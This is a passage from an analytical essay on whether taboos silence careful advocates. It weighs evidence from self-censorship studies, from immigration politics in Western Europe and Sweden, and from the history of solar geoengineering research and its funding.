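A second experiment bears on how Loury's listeners judge a speaker's values. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 1,830 Democrats to divide two dollars between themselves and a person who had made the donation. They gave more to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, presumably because local pressure could explain the choice. By Loury's reasoning, a public donor in an area that Clinton won should have looked more extreme than a private one, because she had defied her neighbours. The researchers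 found no evidence that the Democrats punished her more. Perhaps the Democrats already thought so badly of anyone who gave to the group that donating publicly made no difference.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly state a preference they don't hold because their real one is unacceptable. His best-known application of the idea is to the collapse of communism. As Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin summarise it, many Soviet citizens in the late 1980s opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. Each person who pretended to support the regime helped to keep the others pretending.

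The idea explains how public opinion can reverse while private opinion stays the same. Suppose ten people privately favour a taboo option. The first will say so regardless of what the others do. The second and third will each speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first person speaks, so an observer would conclude that the option has almost no support. Now suppose a small event, such as a surprising election result, makes the second person willing to speak after only one other has. She speaks, which leads the third to speak, then the fourth, and so on until all ten have spoken.

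People can badly misjudge the demand for a taboo option and overestimate support for the respectable view. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin cite a finding that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites favoured racial segregation.

The order in which people speak also matters for inheritance, the last link. The first to speak are those who need the fewest others speaking alongside them. Some may be brave and scrupulous and others reckless, but they will already have written proposals and gathered followers by the time more cautious people join. If a government acts early in the reversal, it may have only those proposals to choose from. The model doesn't imply that early speakers are careless, though, and a reversal that brings everyone back quickly would give careful people time to improve the drafts.

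In their work on self-censorship, Morales and Samahita distinguish falsifying a preference from keeping quiet about it. If careful people who privately doubt the case against the option did either, careless people would make up a larger share of the option's advocates. Falsification would also add respectable voices to the side they doubt, making the case against the option look stronger than those careful people think it is.

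### The spiral of silence

In 1974, the German public opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the best-known theory of political silence, the "spiral of silence." In her account, people fear isolation and constantly try to sense which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are in the minority say less, which makes their side look even weaker and silences more of its supporters. The process resembles Loury's, except that people fear standing alone rather than being misjudged.

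A meta-analysis of many studies of the theory, by Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski, found only a small average effect. That counts against any strong claim that unpopular opinions vanish from conversation. It is weaker evidence about selective silence, because a small average is compatible with a large effect on a few people. Suppose one person in ten has a job at stake, and a penalty cuts the share of this group who will speak from 60 to 20 per cent, while everyone else stays at 60. The overall share falls only from 60 to 56 per cent. The loss to the debate could still be serious if the people with jobs at stake included most of the experts on the subject, but it would hardly matter if they were no more careful or knowledgeable than everyone else.

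### Psychology professors

A survey of psychology professors comes closer to the people the backfire argument is about. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Cory Clark and co-authors interviewed 41 professors in 2021 and used the interviews to design a survey that 470 professors completed. The survey covered ten conclusions that might be taboo in the field. For each conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false.

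The professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. This could mislead anyone who judges expert opinion by what experts say publicly. Suppose 40 professors out of 100 believe a conclusion and 60 reject it. If half of those who believe it speak, and nine in ten of those who reject it, the public hears 20 professors for it and 54 against. Support among those who speak is then 27 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among all 100.

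According to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds* (2024), the professors feared abuse, ostracism and disciplinary action. Yet the psychologist Stewart-Williams, summarising the survey in his newsletter, reports that most of them supported research on taboo topics and felt contempt for people who try to censor science for political reasons. A professor who keeps quiet for fear of her colleagues may be overestimating how many of them would object. Or she may be right to worry, because a few determined colleagues can organise a complaint while the tolerant majority does nothing.

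The survey is good evidence that people with taboo opinions say they withdraw more than their opponents do, but it doesn't show which of them withdraw. A professor who is sure that a taboo conclusion is false has nothing to hide, so the pattern could arise simply because people who lean toward the conclusion have more to be quiet about. Testing the second link would require comparing people who favour the same conclusion, such as a professor who thinks it is probably true and lists the weaknesses in the evidence, and a colleague who is certain and ignores them. If the certain ones were the quietest, the penalty would be silencing people who do badly at stating uncertainty, the first mark of care.

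### Careful people: inferred, not tested

These studies support the claims that an audience changes what people say, that people penalise unpopular statements, and that dissenters shade their views more than conformists do. None of them measured how careful speakers were before and after a penalty, so the claim that careful dissenters fall silent at a higher rate than careless ones is an inference from the models and the assumption that careful people have more to lose.

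The samples also make it hard to extend the results to professional advocates. Braghieri studied undergraduates at two liberal campuses, and those in the first wave were more often female, white and in their later years of study than the student body at Santa Barbara. They received a five-dollar gift card for a short online survey. A civil servant or think-tank researcher has a career at stake, but may also have the tact and track record to protect it.

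Self-reports have a different weakness. In a 2020 poll that Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues cite, 62 per cent of Americans agreed that the political climate prevented them from saying things they believed, because others might find them offensive. Some may have meant that they were afraid to discuss policy, and others that they were being polite at a family dinner. People may exaggerate because they would rather say they were silenced than admit they had nothing to add. They may also understate what they are hiding. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin mention research in which American college graduates expressed less support for immigration restrictions when asked directly than when researchers used a less obtrusive method.

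A direct test wouldn't be very hard to design. Researchers could ask supporters of a taboo option to write a short case for it in private, and have judges who know nothing about the writers score each text on the four marks. They could then offer to publish the texts, with names for a random half of the writers and anonymously for the rest. If the backfire argument is right, writers in the named half who refuse publication should have written better cases than those who agree, and the difference should be smaller or absent in the anonymous half. Some of the material for a test may already exist. In his first wave, Braghieri asked students to write about whether it is acceptable to disrupt talks by controversial speakers, and those in the public group were more likely to defend the disruption and less likely to discuss free speech. His reviewers sorted the answers by the position each student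 took, but someone could also score them for how well the students argued.

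## Does excluding an option from party politics strengthen radical parties?

In a 2019 cover essay for The Atlantic, the journalist David Frum warned that if liberals would not enforce borders, voters would turn to fascists to do it. Frum disliked President Trump but agreed with him that the United States should restrict immigration, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *'The Atlantic': If Liberals Won't Enforce Borders, Fascists Will* (2019). Frum had already written in 2017 that when liberals insist that only fascists will defend borders, "voters will hire fascists to do the job liberals won't do", as quoted in a hostile review, Truthdig's *Fascism by Another Name*.

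Washington Monthly quotes his explanation that demagogues rise by talking about problems that matter to people and that conventional leaders seem unwilling or unable to address. His examples are unemployment in the 1930s, crime in the 1960s and mass immigration now. A taboo can explain a demagogue's rise only where conventional leaders avoided the subject. But politicians in the 1930s talked about unemployment constantly, and demagogues profited because governments had failed to reduce it.

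The reception of Frum's essay suggests that immigration restriction was more disputed than taboo in America. He proposed cutting legal immigration in half, and a leading magazine put the essay on its cover. A writer at Econlib, a free-market economics site, thought he made a serious case and noted that he included a fact about crime that was awkward for many critics of immigration. A writer at Washington Monthly accused him of using manipulated data to support the myth of a crisis. The Truthdig reviewer attacked his motives, describing him as the kind of reasonable conservative who exists to talk liberals into doing what the hard right wants. Of these responses, the Truthdig review is closest to how people treat someone who has broken a taboo.

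The Week's *Open immigration policies are not the route to fascism* objected that Frum had made a prophecy rather than a prediction, because he admitted no uncertainty. His claim can still be tested. If he is right, radical anti-immigration parties should do better where established parties refuse to restrict immigration, and worse where established parties adopt restrictions. Western Europe is a natural place to test this because it has had many such parties over several decades. Most of them are not fascist, so the test concerns a milder outcome than the one Frum feared. It also leaves out the American route, in which an outsider captures an established party instead of building a new one.

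### Cooperating, discussing, adopting

The public argument conflates three things an established party can refuse to do. It can refuse to cooperate with a rival party, neither governing with it nor relying on its votes. Political scientists call an agreement among the established parties to do this a cordon sanitaire. It can refuse to discuss an issue, by leaving it out of speeches and manifestos and changing the subject when someone brings it up. And it can refuse to adopt a policy, perhaps after debating it for years.

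A party can refuse to discuss an option, refuse to adopt it, or refuse to cooperate with the radical party that proposes it, and it can do any one of these without the others. A Christian Democratic party might debate immigration often and reject every proposal to reduce it, yet still accept the radical right's votes on the budget. Another might campaign for large reductions but refuse to govern with the party that first proposed them. Only the refusal to discuss comes close to putting an option beyond debate. Frum's 2019 warning is about refusing to adopt a policy, since in his view liberals who talked about borders but didn't enforce them would still lose voters to fascists. His 2017 sentence is closer to a claim about taboo, because it describes liberals who treat a wish to defend borders as a sign of fascism.

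### Dismiss, oppose or adopt

In *Competition Between Unequals*, the political scientist Bonnie Meguid (2005) analyzed how established parties can respond to a niche party, a newcomer that campaigns on an issue the others have neglected. In the standard theory, voters pick the party whose position is nearest to their own, so an established party wins votes by moving toward the newcomer and loses them by moving away. Meguid added that established parties also affect how much voters care about the issue (salience) and which party they associate with it (ownership).

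| Strategy | Effect on attention to the issue | Effect on who owns it | Expected result for the niche party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss: ignore the issue | Falls | None | Loses votes |
| Oppose: take the other side | Rises | Confirms the niche party's ownership | Gains votes |
| Adopt: take a similar position | Rises | Passes to the established party | Loses votes |

Adopting the policy works in this theory because an established party has governed before, so voters who want the policy may trust it more to deliver. Opposition backfires even when it comes from a party far from the radical one on the political spectrum. A left-wing party that attacks the radical right has few anti-immigration voters to lose, but its attacks keep immigration in the news and show those voters which party shares their view.

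Meguid tested the theory on the votes for green and radical right parties in 17 Western European countries between 1970 and 2000. She concluded that it explained their successes and failures better than electoral rules, social conditions or the standard theory did. She later extended it to parties that seek autonomy for a region. *Ethno-Regional Parties Cannot Be Everything to Everyone* summarises her finding that these parties did worse when established parties dismissed or adopted their issue, and better when established parties opposed them.

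Frum and Meguid would agree that mainstream parties help the radical right by opposing immigration restriction and hurt it by adopting restriction themselves. They disagree about the effect of silence. On Frum's account, it leaves voters who want restriction with no respectable party to vote for, while on Meguid's it persuades voters that the issue isn't important enough to decide their vote.

A politician who dismisses immigration as an issue talks about something else, such as schools. But one who enforces a taboo on the subject publicly shames whoever raised it, and that attracts news coverage. In Meguid's scheme, such shaming resembles opposition, so a taboo enforced this way could help a radical party, even though one kept quietly would harm it.

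### Who joins a party that others shun

The backfire argument also concerns what kind of people take up an abandoned option. In a 2011 book on anti-immigrant parties in Western Europe, David Art argued that where employers, neighbours and other politicians treat membership of such a party as a disgrace, able people with careers to protect stay away, and the party is left with extremists. This is Loury's selection effect applied to party membership.

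The other half of Art's argument supports Frum less. A party full of extremists is usually bad at politics. It quarrels, splits and nominates embarrassing candidates, and many voters who share its views on immigration won't support it. Stigma may therefore make the party worse and keep it small. Careless people would then make up a larger share of the option's advocates but have less influence over what the government does.

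Some Swedish evidence supports the idea that volunteers matter. *Anti-Immigrant Parties, Local Presence and Electoral Success*, a study of the Sweden Democrats in the 2006 and 2010 elections, reports that a local organisation had a substantial effect on the party's vote. If stigma discourages people from running a local branch, it should therefore reduce the party's vote. However, parties tend to open branches where they already have supporters, so existing support may explain some of the apparent effect.

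In his 2024 book on the normalisation of the radical right, Vicente Valentim argues that while a norm against radical right views holds, voters who have those views hide them, and skilled politicians see no future in championing them. Poor leaders take up the views instead and do badly, so everyone concludes that there is no demand. Then something reveals the hidden support, much as news of Trump's local victory did in the Pittsburgh experiment. More skilled politicians come forward to lead these voters, and the party can grow very fast.

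On this account, the party typically has bad leaders while the norm is working, and it becomes a serious contender as its leaders improve. But they improve at winning votes, which isn't one of the four marks of care. A skilled leader may be better than a clumsy one at hiding a policy's drawbacks.

Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug found in 2007 that anti-immigration parties tended to stay extreme when other parties shut them out and to moderate when other parties worked with them. One plausible reason is that a party with a chance of office can gain by softening its programme and removing its wilder members. But established parties are also more willing to work with a party that is already softening, so the moderation could come first. And because extreme parties aren't necessarily careless, a study of ideological positions can't show whether exclusion made anyone less careful.

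### Does copying the policy win the voters back?

In *Does accommodation work?*, Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022) tested Frum's implied remedy on a much larger set of 108 national elections, held in twelve Western European countries between 1976 and 2017. They measured how far 351 established-party manifestos had moved toward or away from restrictive positions since the previous election, and compared those moves with the change in the radical right's vote share.

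A move of one unit toward restriction was associated with a change of 0.04 percentage points in the radical right's vote, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.37. One unit is a large move because the scale is logarithmic, so the ratio of restrictive to permissive statements in the manifesto grows roughly 2.7 times. Radical right parties had been gaining between half a point and two points per election since the mid-1980s. Even a fall of 0.30 points, the result in the interval most favourable to copying, would not have cancelled a typical gain.

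The researchers also used surveys of about 145,000 voters in 70 elections to see who switched parties. When an established party moved one unit toward restriction, the radical right won an extra 0.08 per cent of voters from it and lost an extra 0.04 per cent to it. The gain is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the loss and the net effect are not. By the 2010s, though, such moves led to a statistically significant net flow of voters to the radical right.

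Only one of their many checks matched Meguid's finding. In that check, which used a sample and measures close to hers, radical right parties that had not yet broken through had a slightly lower vote when established parties copied them. The survey data and other versions of the same test didn't confirm this. In a University of Mannheim press release, Cohen concluded that radical right parties have been fairly immune to whatever their established rivals do, and that moderate parties probably copy them because "they simply do not know what else to do".

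These results count against both halves of Frum's prediction. If moving toward restriction makes almost no difference to the radical right's total vote, then holding back from it makes almost no difference either. But Frum wrote about enforcement, which a manifesto only promises. Voters who ignore a tougher manifesto might still respond to a government that reduced immigration, and the study doesn't cover that.

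A second difficulty is that parties are most tempted to harden their positions when they expect to lose voters to the radical right, which would make copying the radical right look worse than it is. Krause and colleagues repeated their analysis with controls for changes in public opinion and got similar results. *When everyone talks about migration* (Schwörer, Engler and Fernández-Garcia, 2026) summarises a study by Thesen (2025), who adjusted for news coverage of immigration instead. He reasoned that heavy coverage affects both how established parties behave and how the radical right performs. After this adjustment, copying went with slower growth in the radical right's vote.

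Schwörer and colleagues looked only at elections in which voters were already worried about immigration or terrorism, where copying the radical right should in theory work best. They found 14 such elections, in 11 countries between 2005 and 2025, involving 37 established parties. Of the 15 parties that moved visibly to the right on migration, nine had a net loss of more than 5% of their previous voters to the radical right. Of the 22 that didn't move, only three lost that large a share.

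The difference is large but has the same weakness, because the parties that moved may have been the ones in most danger. There are also exceptions. Austria's conservative People's Party hardened its position in 2017 and made a net gain from the radical right equal to 3 per cent of its previous vote. The Social Democrats also hardened their position in that election, and lost almost 16 per cent.

Left-wing parties may have more to gain. Schwörer and colleagues also describe a survey experiment suggesting that Denmark's Social Democrats could attract anti-immigration voters with a tougher line, at the risk of losing others to parties further left. A later study of the 2019 Danish election found that the party had not drawn voters from the radical right.

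### Shunning the party and borrowing its programme

An established party can adopt a rival's arguments while refusing to work with it, which Van Spanje calls "parroting the pariah". He argued that this takes votes from the pariah because voters can get the same policy from a party that has a chance of governing. Krause and colleagues instead found that established parties that adopted more restrictive positions lost more voters to the radical right where a cordon sanitaire was in place, and were better at winning voters back where there was none.

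Neither group explains away the other's result. Perhaps when respectable politicians repeat a party's arguments while calling the party untouchable, voters conclude that the politicians don't mean what they say. Jean-Marie Le Pen, who led France's National Front, said that voters "prefer the original to the copy".

Established parties can shut a party out of every coalition and still discuss its main proposal at length, or even enact it. Whatever effect this combination has on votes, it shows that a cordon sanitaire is poor evidence that a policy is taboo. Anyone who argues that a cordon has silenced careful advocates of restriction would need to show that people in respectable parties suffered for advocating it.

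### Sweden's long silence

For decades, refusing to discuss immigration seemed to have kept anti-immigrant parties from succeeding in Sweden. Denmark and Norway had successful anti-immigrant parties, while Sweden had only one, and its success was brief. In *The Immigration Issue and Anti-Immigrant Party Success*, Dahlström and Esaiasson (2009) investigated whether Sweden differed because Swedes didn't want less immigration or because the established parties had chosen not to talk about it.

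Many Swedish voters wanted their country to accept fewer refugees. In 1994, 70 per cent of citizens held this view, compared with 17 per cent of members of parliament. By 2006 the figures were 48 and 8 per cent, and the gap had narrowed only because citizens had changed their minds. On most other policies, the gap between voters and their representatives was a quarter to a third as large. Each year, between 7 and 25 per cent of Swedes named immigration as one of the country's most important problems.

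The parties hardly mentioned immigration. Dahlström and Esaiasson measured the content of the manifestos and the televised leaders' debate before each election from 1970 to 2006. Immigration never took up more than 4 per cent of the manifestos. It took up at most 4 per cent of the time in the debates, except in 2002, when it took up 8 per cent. It got almost no time in the 2006 debate.

The brief exception was New Democracy, which formed shortly before the 1991 election, won 6.7 per cent of the vote and entered parliament. On election night the Liberal leader, Bengt Westerberg, walked out of a television studio when New Democracy's leaders came in. The party had campaigned mainly against high taxes and bureaucracy. In 1994, under a new leader, it devoted 44 per cent of its time in the debate to immigration, and the leaders of all the established parties denounced it in words such as "shameful"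 and "immoral". Its vote fell to 1.2 per cent and it soon disappeared. The party collapsed even though the established parties had enforced the taboo loudly and publicly, but its change of leader and message could also explain the collapse.

The denunciations concealed a split in the Conservative Party. In the same year, 74 per cent of its members of parliament and 78 per cent of its voters wanted fewer refugees, but the Conservative prime minister, Carl Bildt, joined in condemning New Democracy. Four years later, only 28 per cent of the party's members of parliament still took that view, against 71 per cent of its voters. Some members may have been persuaded, some may have left parliament, and some may have been hiding their real views. The survey can't be used to separate these explanations, but it shows that restriction lost most of its supporters among a respectable party's members of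 parliament while the public still wanted it.

In 2002 the Liberals broke the silence on immigration by proposing a language test for new citizens. Other parties accused them of xenophobia, but their vote rose from 4.7 to 13.4 per cent, and 56 per cent of voters named immigration as one of their main issues. The Sweden Democrats, an anti-immigrant party that grew out of a xenophobic group called Keep Sweden Swedish, got 1.4 per cent. This is the best Swedish evidence for Frum, because a mainstream party raised the subject and won far more votes than the radicals did. But it is only one election, and the Liberals campaigned on more than a language test.

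Sweden's established parties were also less silent on immigration than they seemed. Widfeldt read 25 manifestos from 2002, 2006 and 2010 and found that these parties differed, particularly on the centre-left, in how much they wrote about immigration and in what they proposed.

Dahlström and Esaiasson thought the parties' silence had probably helped to keep anti-immigrant parties out. They advised established politicians to continue it: "When they say immigration, you say the economy!" They also acknowledged a drawback, since a lasting gap between voters and representatives is bad for democracy. The Sweden Democrats entered parliament less than a year later.

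### From the opinion corridor to the 2026 election

In 2013 the Swedish political scientist Henrik Ekengren Oscarsson coined the term "opinion corridor" for the range of views that people could express without receiving an instant diagnosis of their mental state. The phrase caught on, and Swedes argued about whether the corridor existed or whether people on the losing side of an argument merely felt persecuted. On immigration, the surveys of voters and members of parliament give some support to the complaint about silence, because a view that about half the public held was very rare among their representatives.

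| Election | Sweden Democrats' vote | What the established parties were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.4% | Avoiding immigration in campaigns |
| 2002 | 1.4% | Liberals propose a language test, others denounce it |
| 2006 | 2.9% | Avoiding immigration again |
| 2010 | 5.7% | Refusing to cooperate with the Sweden Democrats |
| 2014 | about 13% | Refusing to cooperate; the prime minister asks Swedes to open their hearts to refugees |
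| 2018 | 17.5% | Social Democrats and Conservatives harden, but still shun the party |
| 2022 | about 20.5% | Centre-right parties prepare to rely on its votes |
| 2026 | 17.6% (preliminary) | The prime minister holds out cabinet seats |

There are two explanations for the Sweden Democrats' rise. One is that demand for immigration restriction grew while established parties avoided the subject, until voters turned to the only party that offered it. The other is that established parties made the Sweden Democrats respectable by starting to sound like them.

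Dahlström and Sundell (2012), in *A losing gamble*, found some support for the second story in local elections. A 2008 survey reached about 70 per cent of Sweden's 13,000 local politicians and included two questions on whether their municipality and the country should take more or fewer refugees. Dahlström and Sundell used the answers to measure how tough the established parties were in each of 290 municipalities, and compared this with the Sweden Democrats' gains there between 2006 and 2010. They accounted for unemployment, education, crime, immigration and earlier support for nationalist parties.

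Where the established parties as a group were tougher by one standard deviation, the Sweden Democrats' vote was about 7 per cent higher, or 0.28 of a percentage point in a typical municipality, where the party had 4 per cent. A single tough party made no detectable difference. Toughness on the left seemed to matter more than toughness on the right, perhaps because left-wing politicians who became tougher also stopped attacking the Sweden Democrats. The effect is small, and local politicians may simply have shared the local mood that was about to raise the party's vote.

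The timing of the national results fits the first story better, at least up to 2014. The Sweden Democrats more than doubled their vote between 2010 and 2014, while the established parties still shunned them and the government still defended a generous refugee policy. In late 2015, after some 160,000 people had sought asylum within a year, a government led by the Social Democrats tightened the rules. The Sweden Democrats kept growing, but more slowly. Their vote share had risen by about 7 points in 2014, and it rose by about 5 in 2018 and 3 in 2022. Frum could say that growth slowed because the established parties were at last meeting voters' demand for tighter rules. But a party's growth also slows once it has won most of the voters who agree with it, so the results would probably look similar if the policy change had had no effect.

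After the 2022 election, three centre-right parties formed a government that depended on the Sweden Democrats' votes, which ended the cordon sanitaire around the party. The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, raised the possibility of giving the Sweden Democrats cabinet seats if his side won again. The governing parties and the Sweden Democrats lost the September 2026 election with 173 seats to the opposition's 176, according to the Associated Press's *Sweden’s left-leaning opposition wins a narrow majority in national election* (2026).

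IEP's *Wahlmonitor* (2026) reported that the Sweden Democrats had 17.6 per cent of the vote with about 94 per cent of districts counted. This was roughly 3 points less than in 2022 and their first fall since they entered parliament. IEP took this as a sign that voters were wary of a government that included the Sweden Democrats. A supporter of Frum might reply that the party shrank once a respectable government had adopted much of its programme. Or four years of sharing responsibility for a government's record may have cost it some votes, as often happens to parties close to power. One election can't separate these explanations, particularly since exit polls suggested that many conservative voters had switched to the small Liberal party for tactical reasons.

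The last link in the backfire argument is inheritance, and in Sweden more than one party has written the migration restrictions. Social Democratic ministers wrote the rules of 2015, and the Sweden Democrats helped write the migration programme of the government they supported from 2022. By then the Sweden Democrats had moved some way toward the mainstream, much of it while other parties still refused to work with them, contrary to what van Spanje and van der Brug's findings would suggest. Finding out whether the long silence produced careless policy would require comparing how openly the two sets of proposals stated their costs and safeguards.

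## Did the taboo on solar geoengineering research leave the field to private companies?

People also make the backfire argument about scientific research. They say critics of solar geoengineering shamed universities out of running careful experiments and left work in the stratosphere to start-ups.

The leading proposal imitates volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw enough particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet slightly for a while. Aircraft or balloons could release sulphur dioxide at the same height, where it would form fine particles that reflect a little sunlight back to space. Sulphur particles in the lower atmosphere fall out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere they typically last 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). Somebody would have to keep replacing them for as long as governments wanted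 the cooling.

Many scientists would not discuss the idea, mainly because they feared the prospect of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Economists call this moral hazard. The particles might also shift rainfall and monsoons, and would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that acidifies the oceans. If a war or a financial collapse stopped the spraying, the decades of warming it had masked could follow within a few years. Governments might fight over who sets the temperature. Even small experiments cause anxiety because of "what they will lead to next and next and next", the climate scientist Katharine Ricke said in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024).

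### Crutzen's essay

President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers raised the possibility of geoengineering in 1965, but Lawrence and Crutzen, in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, recall only very limited research before the early 2000s. That changed after August 2006, when the chemist Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*. (Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects.)

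Burning fossil fuels releases about 55 million tonnes of sulphur a year, Crutzen wrote, and the resulting particles cancel part of the warming from carbon dioxide. Cleaning up this pollution protects people's lungs but also removes some of the cooling. Crutzen proposed studying whether sulphur placed in the stratosphere could replace the lost cooling. He called the world's efforts to cut emissions grossly disappointing and asked that research on the idea not be taboo, but said nobody should use it to justify weak climate policy.

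Paul Crutzen's colleagues debated whether he should publish the paper. One of them, Mark Lawrence, recalls in C2G's *Remembering Paul Crutzen* that Crutzen took the debate seriously and rewrote the paper many times before going ahead. The journal printed it with six critical commentaries, including one by Lawrence. The climate scientist Gavin (2006) noted in *Geo-engineering in vogue…*, on the blog RealClimate, that this was unusual.

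Critics mostly replied with arguments. A scientist quoted by BioEd Online warned that people who wanted to do nothing about greenhouse gases would use the idea as an excuse. In *No Quick Fix*, the columnist Monbiot (2006) wrote that re-engineering the planet risked a catastrophe as great as the one it was meant to prevent. Crutzen agreed that deep emission cuts would be better but said they looked like "a pious wish". He expected that the method would need 20 years of intensive international research before it could be used.

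The person who did most to break the taboo was careful by all four marks. He stated uncertainty, spelled out drawbacks and safeguards, answered criticism, and kept to lawful and honest means. He was also 72 and had a Nobel Prize, so disapproval could do less harm to him than to a junior colleague. Lawrence later told SRM360, an information site on the subject, that the journal's special section had helped to break the sense of a taboo.

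### Experiments that never flew

Outdoor experiments were harder to carry out. In 2014 researchers at Harvard proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and then measure how the air's chemistry changed. Talati (2025) points out in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that a typical plane flight releases more material. The team openly called it a solar geoengineering experiment, and in 2019 Harvard set up an independent committee, which included Talati, to advise on safety, law and public engagement.

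In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon platform in Sweden without releasing any particles. Leaders of the Indigenous Sami people strongly opposed the flight, and the team called it off on the committee's recommendation. Harvard cancelled the whole experiment in March 2024. Poulin reports in *Experiments, Entrepreneurship, and Community Pushback* that a representative of the Indigenous Environmental Network celebrated by calling the technology a continuation of "racism, colonialism, and white supremacy". That is how people respond to a taboo, but the Sami leaders were being asked to host the test, and a community can refuse to host a test without putting the subject beyond debate.

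Two months after Harvard gave up, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to stop the University of Washington from spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier. The researchers wanted to learn how to brighten clouds over the ocean. The council first learned of the experiment when The New York Times reported it. Independent studies found no harm to health or the environment, and Talati blames the backlash on the failure to consult residents first.

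In 2022, between the Swedish cancellation and these two, a group of academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Among other things, they wanted governments to stop funding research on it. Almost 600 academics now support the initiative. African governments have also asked three times since 2023 that the technology not be used, twice through their environment ministers and once at the United Nations Environment Assembly.

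Outdoor research continued elsewhere. Researchers funded mainly by the Australian government have been testing salt-water sprays over the Great Barrier Reef since 2016, hoping to shade the coral. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced 22 projects in 2025, including five small outdoor experiments. An independent committee oversees them, and Talati sits on that one too.

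### Balloons for sale and a secret particle

The American company Make Sunsets launched its first balloons while SCoPEx's first flight was still pending. Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded the company with Andrew Song in 2022, and they released sulphur dioxide over Mexico that year. After more launches in 2023, the Mexican government announced that it intended to ban the practice, and the company moved to Nevada and California.

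In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the flights. Make Sunsets answered that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total. That amount contains about a billionth of the sulphur that fossil fuels release in a year, by Crutzen's figure. In July the agency said it was aware of the company's activities. Make Sunsets was still launching balloons in February 2026, according to its own posts.

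Make Sunsets earns money by selling "cooling credits". For $10 it releases one gram of sulphur dioxide, which it claims offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. The business is tiny. According to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), the company had $527,318 left at the start of December 2026, enough for about 13 months. It reported its first profitable month in October, but revenue fell by two-thirds to $10,328 in November.

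Stardust Solutions is larger and more serious. Three Israeli physicists founded it in March 2023, two of whom had worked for the Israeli government as nuclear physicists. The company is designing its own reflective particle to replace sulphur, and the means to disperse and monitor it, which it hopes to sell to governments. It had raised $15 million before October 2025, when it announced another $60 million in a round led by Lowercarbon Capital, an American venture firm.

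IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that Stardust's first outdoor experiments could start in April. It is hard to tell whether they did. Talati had already counted Stardust among companies starting to work outdoors without oversight, but Poulin, writing in March 2026 or later, says it is unclear whether any outdoor test has taken place or will. In October, WJG's newspaper column *Chilling effect* (2026) still described the technology as untested.

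Stardust did publish a set of guiding principles and a 14-page framework in the spring. Neither gave details of the particle, according to *Un startup israeliano-american spune că a creat o particulă capabilă să „diminueze” lumina solară* (Hendrik, 2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic. The chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised those details within months. In December another founder, Amyad Spector, co-wrote *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026). Spector and his co-authors accept that the world hasn't decided whether to use the technology, and suggest that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools any decision would need.

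### Public and private money

According to SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?*, known funding for the field reached $267 million by the end of 2025.

| Source of funding | Through 2025 | Committed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $102 million | $101 million |
| Governments | $87.5 million | about $53 million |
| Companies and investors | $77.5 million | none known |

Stardust's $75 million makes up almost all of the commercial money. Its 2025 round was more than twice what the US government is known to have spent on solar geoengineering since 2007. The British government had spent about $15 million by the end of 2025, roughly as much as Stardust raised in its first round, though it has committed a further $49 million.

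Public and charitable funding grew too. The whole field received $19.1 million between 2011 and 2015, and $214 million between 2021 and 2025. Excluding all commercial money, the later total is still at least $136 million, about seven times the earlier one. This growth suggests that public and charitable funders were not avoiding the subject as disreputable.

The Salata Institute (2024), Harvard's climate centre, put worldwide research funding from 2008 to 2021 at about $95 million, considerably more than SRM360's figures suggest. Sanborn and Sapinski, two critics of the field, compiled a database of 43 funders and 166 recipients for *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026). They too found rapid growth, from less than $6 million in 2020 to $30 million in 2024, and about $120 million in 2025 if Stardust's latest round is included. By their count, governments made up less than 12 per cent of the funders,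 private investors just over 20 per cent, and philanthropies more than half.

### Did careful researchers withdraw?

Most researchers carried on with computer models. Since 2011 the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups run the same scenarios on different climate models, has produced 170 peer-reviewed publications, which report many drawbacks of the technology. The models indicated that reflecting sunlight could hold down temperatures but could not control temperature and rainfall at the same time. In 2022 another group's simulations showed uneven cooling, with a possible "warming hole" over the North Atlantic, a region that cools or fails to warm while its surroundings warm. Many more researchers publish such drawbacks now than in 2006.

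By 2024 the Salata Institute thought research on solar geoengineering was no longer taboo, and that work was slow because people worried about its risks. Others think the taboo lasted longer. Homeland Security News Wire's *What Are the Geopolitical Risks of Manipulating the Climate?* quotes Emmi Yonekura, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, as saying that some geoengineering technologies had been "almost taboo to talk about". According to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), most scientists and policymakers didn't dare discuss the idea for decades, but in October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate.

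The second link, unequal withdrawal, looks most plausible for outdoor stratospheric experiments. Harvard's team had an advisory committee and announced its purpose, but never released any material. Make Sunsets launched its balloons without first taking these steps. If just these two projects are counted, withdrawal was unequal, since only the careful one stopped.

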